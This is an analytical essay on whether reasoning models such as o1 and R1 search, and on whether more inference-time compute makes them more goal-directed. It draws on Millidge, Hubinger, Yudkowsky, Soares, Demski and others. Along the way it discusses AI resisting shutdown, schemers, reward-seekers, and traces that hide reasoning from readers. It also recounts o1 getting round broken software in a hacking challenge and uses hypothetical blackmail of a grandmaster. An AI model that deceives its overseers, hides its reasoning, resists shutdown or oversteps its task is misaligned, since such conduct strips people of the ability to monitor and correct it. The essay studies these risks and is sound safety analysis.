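# Do reasoning models search? Inference-time compute and goal-directedness in language models

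## Online search, learned heuristics and reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Most of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. OpenAI announced the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024, and OpenAI's o3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed within a few months. These models do much better than earlier language models on mathematics, programming and science questions, and they tend to do better when they write more.

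It is unclear what happens in those traces. A model that writes thousands of words on a problem may be searching, which means generating candidate answers or plans for the case at hand, evaluating where each one leads, and choosing on that basis. Or it may be applying learned heuristics, which are responses stored in the network during training, without comparing options anew. It is also unclear whether more reasoning of this kind makes a system more consequentialist.

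In this literature, a consequentialist system chooses actions by their expected effects on some outcome. The term does not refer to the moral theory of the same name. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this as doing X because one predicts it will lead to a preferred outcome Y. One of its examples is a chess program that looks far ahead and plays the move with the best expected result.

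People who are pessimistic about AI risk often have such a planner in mind. A system that compares many routes to its goal will find that some actions, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, help with almost any goal. Search can find this instrumental behaviour even if nobody trained the system to do it. Arbital attributes resistance to shutdown and deception of programmers to a degree of consequentialism combined with some understanding of the relevant domain. A network that maps an input to an output in one pass, without comparing alternatives, cannot use search to find strategies that its training never rewarded.

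The contrast is not sharp, though. Arbital also describes "pseudoconsequentialist" systems, such as a rat in a maze it has learned. The rat repeats the turns that led to food last time, and it reaches the food again as long as the walls haven't moved. Such habits can include instrumental behaviour if that behaviour was rewarded in training. Evidence that reasoning models run on heuristics would therefore be somewhat reassuring, but it would not settle whether they pursue goals.

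### Direct and amortized optimization

Much of this discussion relies on the distinction between direct and amortized optimization that Beren Millidge drew in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a 2022 post written at the AI safety company Conjecture. A navigation program performs direct optimization when it generates possible routes to work from the map and this morning's traffic, estimates how long each would take and picks the quickest. A driver who has made the trip for ten years performs amortized optimization when she turns left at the church without considering other routes. She put in the effort of finding a good route long ago, and that effort has been spread over every trip since.

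In symbols, let $x$ be the trip (start, destination and traffic), $y$ a route, and $L(y, x)$ the time that route would take. Direct optimization solves a new problem for each trip:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_{y} L(y, x)$$

Amortized optimization fits a single function $f_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, to a whole dataset $D$ of past trips and the good routes $y^*$ that went with them:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D}\big[\ell\big(y^*, f_\phi(x)\big)\big], \qquad \hat{y}(x) = f_{\phi^*}(x)$$

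Here $\ell$ measures how far the function's route is from the good one. Millidge's formulas have the same structure, but they are for statistical inference, where the unknown is a set of parameters rather than a route. The navigation program minimises over routes once the trip is known, while amortized optimization minimises over the parameters of $f$ beforehand and then only has to evaluate $f$ for the trip.

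Direct and amortized optimization would give different results even with unlimited computing power. Direct optimization would find the quickest route. Amortized optimization would learn the best possible model of the routes in its dataset. If no driver in the dataset had found the quickest route, that model would give it little probability.

On an ordinary morning, however, the program and the commuter take the same streets. When the bridge is closed, the program reroutes, while a commuter acting purely on habit drives up to the barrier. This is why so much of the evidence on reasoning models comes from unfamiliar problems.

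Amortized optimization takes little compute to use, and Millidge notes that almost all of contemporary machine learning relies on it. Direct optimization has done very well in narrow, fully known domains such as board games, but it struggles when there are very many possible actions, chance plays a large part, or some relevant facts are hidden. Many strong systems are hybrids, in which learned functions propose and score the candidates that a search then compares. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to narrow its search to likely moves and another to evaluate the resulting positions.

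Millidge thinks direct optimizers and amortized systems differ in how safe they are. A direct optimizer with enough computation can act in ways that diverge arbitrarily from its earlier behaviour, because a deeper search may find options that a shallower one missed. For example, a navigation program running on a faster processor might find a new route that cuts through a hospital car park. An amortized system's behaviour in a new situation depends on how its learned function generalises, and Millidge expects it to stay close to what the system did before.

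More computation lets a direct optimizer search further, whereas it makes an amortized system fit its data more closely. Millidge argues that if the data give little weight to unsafe conduct, more computation should make the amortized system safer, and the main remaining danger is that it generalises wrongly. He also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability from amortized systems, because a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while a purely learned chess player would have to see millions of games.

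Finally, designers have more ways to shape an amortized system than a direct optimizer. Millidge reads Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists, as describing a direct optimizer of unbounded power. The behavior of such a system depends entirely on its reward function, whereas designers can also shape an amortized system through their choice of training data. Millidge guessed that advanced AI would be a mostly amortized hybrid, but said he was highly uncertain.

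These arguments are strongest for the pure cases. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, another writer's 2023 summary of the post, treats direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum. A reader replied there that something very like a direct optimizer can be built even if some or all of its parts are learned functions, citing DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero.

The argument about data also has a gap. It is fairly convincing for a model trained on human text, most of which records ordinary human conduct. But reinforcement learning reinforces whatever the model did in its own successful attempts, and nothing ensures that this resembles what a person would have done.

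Millidge classed language models as amortized optimizers, but in the last footnote of his 2022 post he suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, where a user asks a model to write out its steps, elicits "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". He compared this to the way people mostly act on autopilot but can plan when a task is new and they concentrate. By 2024, developers were training models to write out their steps at length.

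### How reasoning training works

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with the computation the model used while working on a problem. The second kind is called inference-time compute or test-time compute.

The exam was AIME, a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic scale. If accuracy follows a straight line on such a plot, each gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, so gaining the last few points takes far more compute than gaining the first few.

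*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces inference-time compute to models that predate large language models and that adjusted themselves to unusual inputs at the time of use. The new step in o1 was training a language model to make productive use of a long trace, and inference budgets have grown quickly since. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs, gives a rough progression in his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026): o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and current systems that wrap models in further software for days or weeks.

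OpenAI did not specify in its announcement where o1's rewards came from, and outsiders still dispute parts of the model's design. The best-documented training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced two months after o1. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models usually took its reward from a second network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running a program against tests.

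*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, meaning a model without reasoning training. The paper gives enough detail to follow a single update, which went as follows.

1. The training program drew 32 questions and had the current model write 16 separate traces for each, 512 in all. Sampling involves some randomness, so the 16 traces differed. Each could run to 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the developers later doubled that limit.
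2. A rule-based check scored every trace. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and for code it ran test cases. A smaller requirement concerned layout: the model had to put its reasoning between designated markers. No part of the score depended on the quality of the reasoning.
3. The program compared each trace with the others for the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of trace $i$, its "advantage" is

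$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

4. The program then adjusted the network's parameters so that traces with a positive advantage became more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Two safeguards kept the step small: a cap on how much any probability could count in one update, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

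If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, and 4 of the 16 traces are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct trace then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training strongly reinforces rare successes on hard questions. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the scores are identical and the question contributes nothing to the reward signal.

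DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew throughout, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward had no term for length. Both accuracy and length jumped when the developers raised the token limit at about step 8,200.

The RLVR update treats a trace as one unit, so if a successful trace contains a pointless detour, the update strengthens the detour too. A model that reaches the right answer earns the same credit whether it tried four approaches and rejected three or recognised the problem type and applied the standard method. RLVR therefore rewards search only where search produces more right answers than recall does, and a rising score could mean that training has strengthened either one.

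In Millidge's scheme, RLVR is a form of amortization. Training uses the reward only to update a learned function, which the network then applies to new inputs. But the function produces long texts, in which the model can lay out alternatives, assess them and pick one. A habit of writing such texts would be a learned heuristic for conducting a search. Much of the disagreement about reasoning models arises because both descriptions, amortization and search, can be true at different levels.

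There is a theoretical reason to expect training to favour search on some tasks. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, treat optimization as a quantity that developers can spend at either of two levels, on tuning the network during training or on search by the network when it runs. Suppose an environment contains $N$ situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total budget $P$. Building a network that performs an amount $x$ of optimization at run time uses up $f(x)$ of that budget, and training must spread the remainder over all $N$ situations. The amount of run-time search that gives the best result is then

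$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If the penalty $f$ is smooth and gets steeper as $x$ increases, the maximum lies where $f'(x) = N$, so more variety justifies more search. For example, someone who only drives to work does better to memorise the route, while a taxi driver with ten thousand possible destinations does better to learn to read a map.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They also thought that conditions in 2019 mostly favoured networks that were bundles of heuristics, since developers used vastly more computation to train networks than to run them. They expected pressure towards short running times to discourage search and the ability to store intermediate results to encourage it. Reasoning models run for much longer and can store intermediate results in the trace, so on this account both changes should favour search. It is harder to judge how large $N$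 is for contest mathematics. The problems are all different, but many can be solved with the same few dozen techniques, and a model that has learned those techniques may need little search.

### Four places where search can happen

Training is itself a search. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search a space of possible parameters for those that score well. RLVR does this by trying out traces and reinforcing the successful ones. But that search ends before a user asks a question, so it tells us little about whether the trained model searches when it answers.

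A program around the model can also search, by sampling many answers and selecting among them. This external search can improve results a lot. Without changing the model, OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% by taking the most common answer among 64 samples, and to 93% by ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function.

For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI further trained a model based on o1, sampled many candidate programs for each problem and submitted 50 of them. It chose the 50 using test cases and a scoring function, and earned 213 points, compared with the average of 156 it would have earned by choosing at random.

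The difference is even starker in Go. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, had an Elo rating of 5,185 when a tree search used its network to look ahead, and 3,055 when the network played its most probable move without search. A gap of 200 points corresponds to winning three games in four. They also trained the network to predict the moves that the tree search had chosen, so the moves it chose without search came to reflect the results of earlier searches. Fast, strong answers from other networks may also depend on searches done earlier.

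External search has limits when the selection rule is crude. Brown reports that majority voting raised the accuracy of Minerva, an earlier language model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but that such gains level off before 100 samples. One reason, Liu writes in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on Brown's talk, is that the samples are correlated and may all repeat the same mistake.

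In-context search, by contrast, takes place within a single trace, and claims that reasoning models "search" are mostly claims about the trace. A language model produces one token per forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers), and every pass takes in the text so far. The model can therefore use the trace as a scratchpad, where it proposes an approach, judges it a few hundred words later and abandons it. Brown points out that this process is serial, so each step can build on the one before, but the user has to wait. Sampling many separate answers is faster but uses computation less efficiently.

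Search might also occur inside a single forward pass, where nobody can read it. Millidge thought this would be hard for current architectures, because search usually needs repetition and a pass has a fixed length with no loops or branches. He considered search across successive passes a separate possibility, in which earlier passes leave information in the tokens for later ones, perhaps encoded in the wording in a way no reader would notice.

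A trace is therefore an imperfect guide to how the network reached its answer. It may leave out comparisons the network made internally, and it may show deliberation over alternatives when the answer was in effect fixed before the first word.

### Telling search from its imitations

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network behaved as though it planned, and it improved with extra computation during play, but it had no built-in planner, and complex learned heuristics could have produced the same behaviour. The paper therefore sets three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences,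 and be influenced by them when it acts.

With small changes these conditions serve for reasoning models as well:

- Does the system generate candidates, more than one, for the problem at hand?
- Does it evaluate their consequences, in the sense of working out where each one leads?
- Does that evaluation determine the choice, so that a different evaluation would have produced a different choice?

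The third condition is stricter than the original, which requires only that plans influence action. It needs to be stricter because a language model can write an evaluation that doesn't affect what it does next. Similarly, a commuter meets the first two conditions but not the third if she says that she could take the tunnel or the bridge and that the tunnel is probably quicker today, but then takes the bridge as she always does.

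Several familiar procedures are only partly search by this test. Majority voting generates many candidates and counts them without evaluating where any of them leads. Ranking by a scoring function comes closer if the score tracks whether an answer would work. A reader of the 2023 summary of Millidge objected that a language model with its randomness turned off already picks the highest-scoring token at every step, which looks like direct optimization. The model does choose among candidates by score, but the score is a learned probability for the next token. This fails the second condition unless the network has computed within the pass what each token would lead to.

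The conditions also require different kinds of evidence. Anyone who reads a trace can see whether it mentions several candidates. To establish that an evaluation determined the choice, a researcher has to change the evaluation and see whether the choice changes too, which is why Bush and colleagues altered the plans they found inside their network and watched how it then played. Success at the task is weaker evidence than either a trace or an intervention. Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably because a person searched for a good design, but the cap is not itself an optimizer.

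Passing the test would show that a system searches, but not what the search is about. In a proof, the consequences of a step are further steps, so a model that explores them well is at most a consequentialist about proofs. Arbital similarly classes chess programs as consequentialists over a narrow domain. It treats as concerning only systems whose forecasts cross from one domain into another, as when a person wins a chess game in order to win a tournament, use the prize money to rent a car, and use the car to fetch milk.

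Inferring a stable goal from search also requires an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues, who did more than most to connect the two, concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

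## Arguments over whether more reasoning makes a system more consequentialist

Before o1, the most capable language models did not look much like planners. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could discuss almost any subject but lost track of what it was doing in long outputs. Some researchers took this as a sign that AI could become very knowledgeable without pursuing goals. Reasoning models put that hope in doubt because their developers reward them for results and let them think longer to improve those results.

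The argument for worrying about such systems is older than the systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky made much of it in September 2021, in a long online debate with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic alignment researcher. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have restated it several times since. It has three premises:

1. Solving hard problems requires search over outcomes.
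2. Training that rewards outcomes strengthens whatever search succeeds.
3. Search that is good enough for hard problems does not stay within the task.

If all three premises are true, a developer who trains a model to reason better also makes it more consequentialist, and the model's search will eventually find instrumental behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares hedge these premises and don't number them as I have here. Yudkowsky repeatedly reminded Ngo that he was describing what happens by default, with the training methods developers are likely to find first.

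### The case for the three premises

Yudkowsky thinks of a hard problem as one that requires finding an action whose effects in a complicated world lead to a high-scoring result. Even a simple goal may then require complicated actions. A rulebook of "if you see this, do that" entries would be unmanageably long if it covered every case, but a system that models its surroundings and searches for actions does not need one.

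Yudkowsky and Soares tell a gradual version of this story in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even small amounts of learning, prediction and planning help an animal, so evolution keeps adding more. One of their examples is a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. The wasp leaves a dead cricket at the entrance of her burrow, inspects the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

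Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, applied the idea to long projects. Large engineering projects involve many surprises, and a system can finish one only if it keeps returning to the same target after each surprise. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. *Resources for Chapter 3*, another part of the book's companion, uses nearly the same definition.

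The premise about training relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who were good at tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting each other, and the brains this produced later designed nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky infers that training on hard enough tasks will find general ways of getting results. He does not think the search has to happen in one part of the system. When a cat misses a mouse, small changes occur throughout its brain, and the changed parts come to work together to catch mice even if none of them plans.

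Yudkowsky used the example of an AI that drives red cars to explain why search would spread beyond its task. He said the first red-car driver that training finds will probably drive blue cars too, because the skill is the same, although an engineer could in principle make it incapable of doing so. Ngo suggested a planner that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but said a user could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical, and it would then plan for the real world with no change to its internals. A researcher quoted in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a similar point, that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search itself, though people look for it in the AI that carries out the plan.

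Soares adds that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it to pursue. People evolved to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to go along with having many descendants, and then they invented birth control. A system that is very good at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky doubted that the first dangerous AI would look like GPT-3, partly because GPT-3, unlike MuZero, could not be run at a greater search depth. He expected the dangerous system to have a dial that made it more dangerous when turned up. In reasoning models, inference-time compute is at least a candidate for such a dial.

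Ngo was reassured that language models had learned some reasoning without first having to master complex reinforcement-learning environments, and said he would be significantly less optimistic if that had been necessary. Reasoning models fall somewhere between these two cases, since their reinforcement learning comes after training on text.

### Objections to the way developers trained o1

Two months after OpenAI announced o1, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that the model was a step backwards for safety. One of his reasons concerned values. GPT-4 picked up common-sense limits from human text without anybody having to define them, which Demski calls informal alignment. For example, if someone asks it for a plan to manufacture paperclips, it doesn't propose turning the solar system into paperclips, and if asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, it doesn't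 count killing everyone as a success.

Demski also thinks the limits are fragile. A network's version of a human concept differs from the original in odd places, and strong optimization tends to find them. Reinforcement learning strongly optimizes a reward that somebody has specified, so he expects that getting the specification exactly right will matter again. In the comments, he conceded that his picture of what MIRI used to fear was a caricature. He also said that GPT-4 had made safety look easier than he had expected at that level of ability, though not easy.

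His other reason concerned the text a model writes as it reasons. When GPT-4 writes out its steps, he thinks the words are in a weak sense how it reaches the answer, because nobody has trained it to prompt itself cleverly. The training of o1 rewards any pattern in the text that leads to better answers. The pattern could be better reasoning, or wording that influences the model in ways no reader would notice, and in principle the text could become a private language.

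Demski's point about the text is about whether anyone could see a model planning, and not about whether it plans. Another critic, writing in December 2024, linked reinforcement learning to planning more directly. In ordinary language-model training, the model learns to predict each token $t_i$ of an existing text from the tokens before it, so training maximises

$$\sum_i \log \pi_\phi(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

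where $\pi_\phi$ is the probability the model gives to a token. In reinforcement learning the model writes the tokens itself, and training maximises the expected reward $R$ of the whole sequence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t_1, \dots, t_n \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R(t_1, \dots, t_n)\big]$$

A token is good under the first formula if the human author would have written it next, and under the second if it leads to a reward, perhaps thousands of tokens later. Under the second formula, even a dull remark earns credit if it sets up a correct answer on the next page. The critic concluded that training with the second formula rewards planning ahead and removes the pull towards human-level ability that comes from imitating people.

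That seems to describe the incentive correctly, although the contrast is a matter of degree. People plan what they write, so a model has to predict some of their plans to predict their text well.

One commenter replied to the critic that developers were using reinforcement learning to get correct answers to questions, not to get things done in the world, so the usual worries applied only in part. The commenter took little comfort in this, because users want their work done, not just advice, and a short prompt telling a smart model to pursue a goal with its tools is enough to make it an agent.

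### Whether readable reasoning makes up for more planning

A model that plans more could still be safer if people can read its plans. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), a survey written for a training programme for safety researchers, Ryan Kidd took a weakly positive view of reasoning models, largely because humans or other AIs can check more of a model's thinking when more of it happens in text. This view depended on developers not moving to models that reason in vectors of numbers instead of words, as Meta had tried with a method called Coconut.

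His other points had less to do with planning:

- Running o3 at full effort cost about $3,000 for a single visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI test. If the first human-level AIs cost that much, nobody could immediately run hundreds of millions of copies, as some risk scenarios assume. Kidd noted that the costs were falling about tenfold a year.
- Reasoning models may need fewer parameters for the same ability, which makes them easier to steal, but a thief without a lot of money could do little with one.
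- Smaller networks might be easier to interpret, or harder if they pack the same number of concepts into less space.

Kidd at first also thought that reinforcement learning on reasoning traces would be process-based supervision, where training scores the steps as well as the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, objected that much of the reward would depend on outcomes alone. He considered a mixture of process and outcome rewards even worse, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to use euphemisms. Kidd withdrew the claim and wrote that more reinforcement learning on traces would be bad news for safety. R1-Zero's reward ignored the quality of the reasoning, which supports Kokotajlo's claim about outcomes.

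Kokotajlo gave a fuller view in the comments under Demski's post, where he ranked four kinds of system from safest to least safe:

1. Ordinary language models with light training on human preferences and a lot of software around them.
2. Models trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep the text faithful to the reasoning.
3. The same without those measures, so that the text drifts into a private jargon.
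4. Models that reason in vectors and never have to put their thoughts into words.

He expected ability to increase down the list, and companies to move down it, rationalizing each step. He also stressed that readable reasoning lets developers notice when they have failed to give a model good values, and try again, but does not itself give the model those values.

A commenter replying to the December 2024 critic defends reasoning models more directly. The commenter imagines a large network that learns to answer questions like "what is 6 + 2 modulo 5?" without writing out any steps. A smaller network cannot do this, but it becomes just as accurate after training that rewards worked solutions with the right final answer. At equal ability, the commenter would prefer the smaller network because it writes out more of its work.

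The critic objected to holding ability fixed, because reinforcement learning mainly makes models more capable and the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of capability. The defence therefore works only if developers would have reached the same ability just as soon by building bigger networks.

The defence also depends on the text meaning what it appears to mean. Demski pointed out that rewarding a model for understandable reasoning would not remove hidden patterns, because clear text can still carry them. He was more hopeful about training in which another program rewords the trace so that only its ordinary meaning survives, though the rewording would have to vary a great deal to work.

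### The dispute over feedback and chess

The longest exchange under Demski's post was about how often a model gets feedback during training. One commenter argued that frequent feedback leaves a model little room to develop its own instrumental strategies. The commenter thought rare feedback would leave plenty of room, but would be so inefficient that it would lose out to every other way of building AI.

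A defender of the post replied with two examples that seemed feasible: a model rewarded only for a complete formal proof, and one rewarded only for winning a text-based game. But the two had different things in mind. The commenter meant tasks lasting one to ten years with no reward along the way. The defender was thinking of a scale from human-preference training, where rewards are dense, to chess, where they are sparse, and thought o1 was moving towards chess.

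R1-Zero is well towards the sparse end of the defender's scale because it received only one score for each whole trace, yet the method was competitive. There is no comparable result for the commenter's ten-year tasks, so that part of the prediction has not been disproved.

Both sides then used chess as evidence. The commenter said that chess programs have long been superhuman and that the game gives them little reason to seek power. The defender said that chess involves plenty of instrumental strategy, but that this strategy stays within the game because chess is a closed mathematical world. Language models deal with the real world, the defender argued, so equal skill at navigating it would be much more worrying.

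### The amount, scope and objective of search

Both descriptions of chess are accurate. They seem to conflict because "more consequentialist" can refer to at least three quantities. A system that searches picks an action like this:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, A_n} U\big(M(a)\big)$$

Here $A_n$ is the set of $n$ candidate actions the system considers, $M(a)$ is its prediction of what would follow from action $a$, and $U$ is the score it gives that prediction. The amount of search is the number of candidates and how far ahead the system follows each one. The scope is the kinds of action that can get into $A_n$ and the parts of the world that $M$ covers, and the objective is $U$.

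Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did an enormous amount of search, but only within chess. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use it to distinguish levels of optimization, since its engineers wanted fame and promotions while Deep Blue only chose moves in a chess game.

Now suppose someone asks a system with general knowledge for a plan to beat a grandmaster. In an example from these debates, the plan is to ask him how his trip to Madrid went, so that he realises his opponent knows about his affair and deliberately loses. The plan is alarming because the system's predictions now extend beyond chess to the grandmaster's marriage, even though the objective is still to win a game and the system may have considered only a handful of options.

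Giving a model more time to think increases the amount of search but does not by itself change the objective. It may slightly widen the scope, because a longer search reaches more unusual candidates, but only if the model can propose them and predict their effects. Deep Blue, for example, would still have considered only chess moves with a thousand times the computing power.

### How well the premises hold

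**Hard problems require search.** This claim is about how much search is needed, and it is most convincing for problems unlike anything in training. It is weaker for other problems, because there are several ways to solve them. Yudkowsky allowed that a shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture in number theory by combining a vast store of memorised proof patterns with a very deep search. He also said that in 2008 he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, would be possible with so little general intelligence.

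An earlier model may also have done the search. In a comment on Kidd's survey, the writer Gwern noted that every problem o1 solves can become training data for its successor. Developers can cut the dead ends out of the transcript and train the next model on the clean version, which gives it a better intuition for such problems. In Millidge's terms, direct optimization in one model becomes amortized optimization in the next.

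Gwern also argued that extra search raises scores immediately, but that the gains soon level off. Even early computers could examine more positions than a grandmaster does, but they did not solve chess in the 1960s because the hard part is examining the right positions. If that is correct, more search has limited effects on a given model, and a better model matters more.

Soares's link between long tasks and wanting has a similar weakness. His example was writing a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. One commenter replied that a writer can split this into several short tasks by deciding what will happen, making a note of it, and then adding the hints. Another accepted the link for tasks where outside events keep interfering, but not for design work, such as designing a rocket.

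Training on outcomes strengthens whatever search succeeds, but it strengthens successful recall just as much. It also doesn't settle what objective the model ends up with. Models that exploit their reward are commonly compared to people in Hanoi in 1902, who started farming rats because the government paid for rat tails. But the rat farmers wanted money before the scheme began, whereas a model does not start out wanting reward. Training uses the reward to change the model, and the changed model may or may not care about reward.

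Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that would earn about the same reward in training because they lead to nearly the same behaviour. Fitness-seekers pursue reward or something close to it, such as being deployed. Schemers behave well in training to gain influence, which they want for some other purpose. A kludge is a patchwork of more specific motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

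Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks reward-seeking is plausible because it is a single simple goal that applies everywhere, and sees signs of something like it in some current models. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning about why it should behave well for now, and that step may weaken during training if the model never needs it. The danger from a reward-seeker would depend partly on the length of the episode it cares about. One that wants reward for a short task can take too few actions to gain much power, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode can take many more.

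Soares does not expect models to pursue exactly what they were rewarded for either. He expects "a tangled web of correlates", which sounds a lot like a kludge. He and his critics disagree about whether a model like this would steer towards particular outcomes when circumstances change, or stop behaving coherently.

I think the weakest premise, as a general claim, is that good search does not stay within the task, since chess engines search well and consider only moves in the game.

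Chess engines are an unusual case, though, because their designers could write down every legal move, which nobody can do for a task like running a business. A language model has also learned about people, companies and computers before its reasoning training begins. Deep Blue searched only chess moves, so it could not have planned to blackmail Kasparov whatever its objective was. A reasoning model has the knowledge to plan blackmail, but it is an open question whether its search uses that knowledge.

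Defenders of the premise often point to a hacking exercise in which o1 got around broken software to win a challenge that should have been unwinnable. They argue that a version of o1 that tried, reflected and backtracked on hard questions but didn't do this would have to be more complex, which is the same argument as the one about red and blue cars. The case is some evidence that persistence carries over from answering questions to taking actions. But o1 was still trying to win the challenge, so the case provides little evidence on whether the model had acquired an objective of its own.

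The base model may be the strongest limit on the scope of a reasoning model's search. A commenter under Demski's post observed that a model which backtracks relies heavily on what it learned from human text to decide what to try next. It therefore mostly tries what a person might have tried, and many other options never come up. Enough reinforcement learning can change this. The commenter thought this might eventually happen in mathematics, where a computer can check any number of attempts, but much less data is available for more ambitious goals.

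This should help a lot against bizarre plans like the one with the solar system, but less against ordinary wrongdoing, because human text contains many examples of fraud, blackmail and coups.

A system can also think of a harmful plan and reject it. A reviewer of Soares's post pointed out that an AI might want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority whenever the two conflict, as it does in many people. Ngo had made a related suggestion in 2021, that training could perhaps produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators. That may be true, but it assumes the system is so capable that 1% of its thinking is enough, which is a much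 stronger assumption than assuming that it searches.

Finally, the word "wants" obscures some of the disagreement. By Soares's definition, a model wants things even if it only pursues what its user asks for, does so openly, and stops when the user changes the request. Critics objected that arguments about AI risk depend on a different kind of wanting. A defender answered that it makes sense to establish first that capable systems want things, and then to argue about whether people can see and control what they want. That order is reasonable, but the first step doesn't establish anything about what the systems' objectives are.

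On balance, the premises make it likely that training on hard problems increases the amount of search, at least on unfamiliar problems. A wider scope is also possible, and is more likely when the training tasks involve acting in the world. The premises give much less reason to expect a particular objective.

### What each side should expect to see

A critic of Soares's post asked for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others, and offered one, that AIs will manage long tasks, including writing books with foreshadowing, without goals that carry over from one situation to another. In 2021 Ngo imagined an agent that learned to run experiments lasting hours or days but lost coherence over weeks. Yudkowsky expected abilities to extend further, and mentioned a language model that handled texts about ten times as long as those it had trained on. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that one test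 for shallow patterns is to give a system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails.

Several of these observations have more than one explanation. A model that works around an obstacle may have searched for a way past it, or it may be repeating a habit that earned rewards in training. Comparing the same model at different stages of training helps distinguish the two. Longer reasoning could also improve a model's behavior by giving it time to recall a rule. The opposing views in the table come from different groups of critics. Some doubt that models search much, while others accept that they search but expect the search to stay within the task.

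| Observation | Pessimists expect | Opposing views expect |
|---|---|---|
| Amount: problems unlike those in training | Models still solve many of them, and longer reasoning helps | Accuracy drops quickly, and longer reasoning adds little |
| Amount: a researcher alters an evaluation in the trace | The model's choice changes to match | The choice often stays the same |
| Scope: something blocks the task | The model looks for ways round it outside the task, more so when it reasons for longer | The model tries other approaches within the task, or stops and reports the problem |
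| Scope: reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone | Instrumental behaviour increases in unrelated settings | It increases only in settings that resemble the training |
| Objective: the user changes the instructions | The model keeps steering towards some of the same outcomes | Its aims change with the instructions |
| Objective: tasks much longer than those in training | The model holds to its aim | It drifts or loses track |
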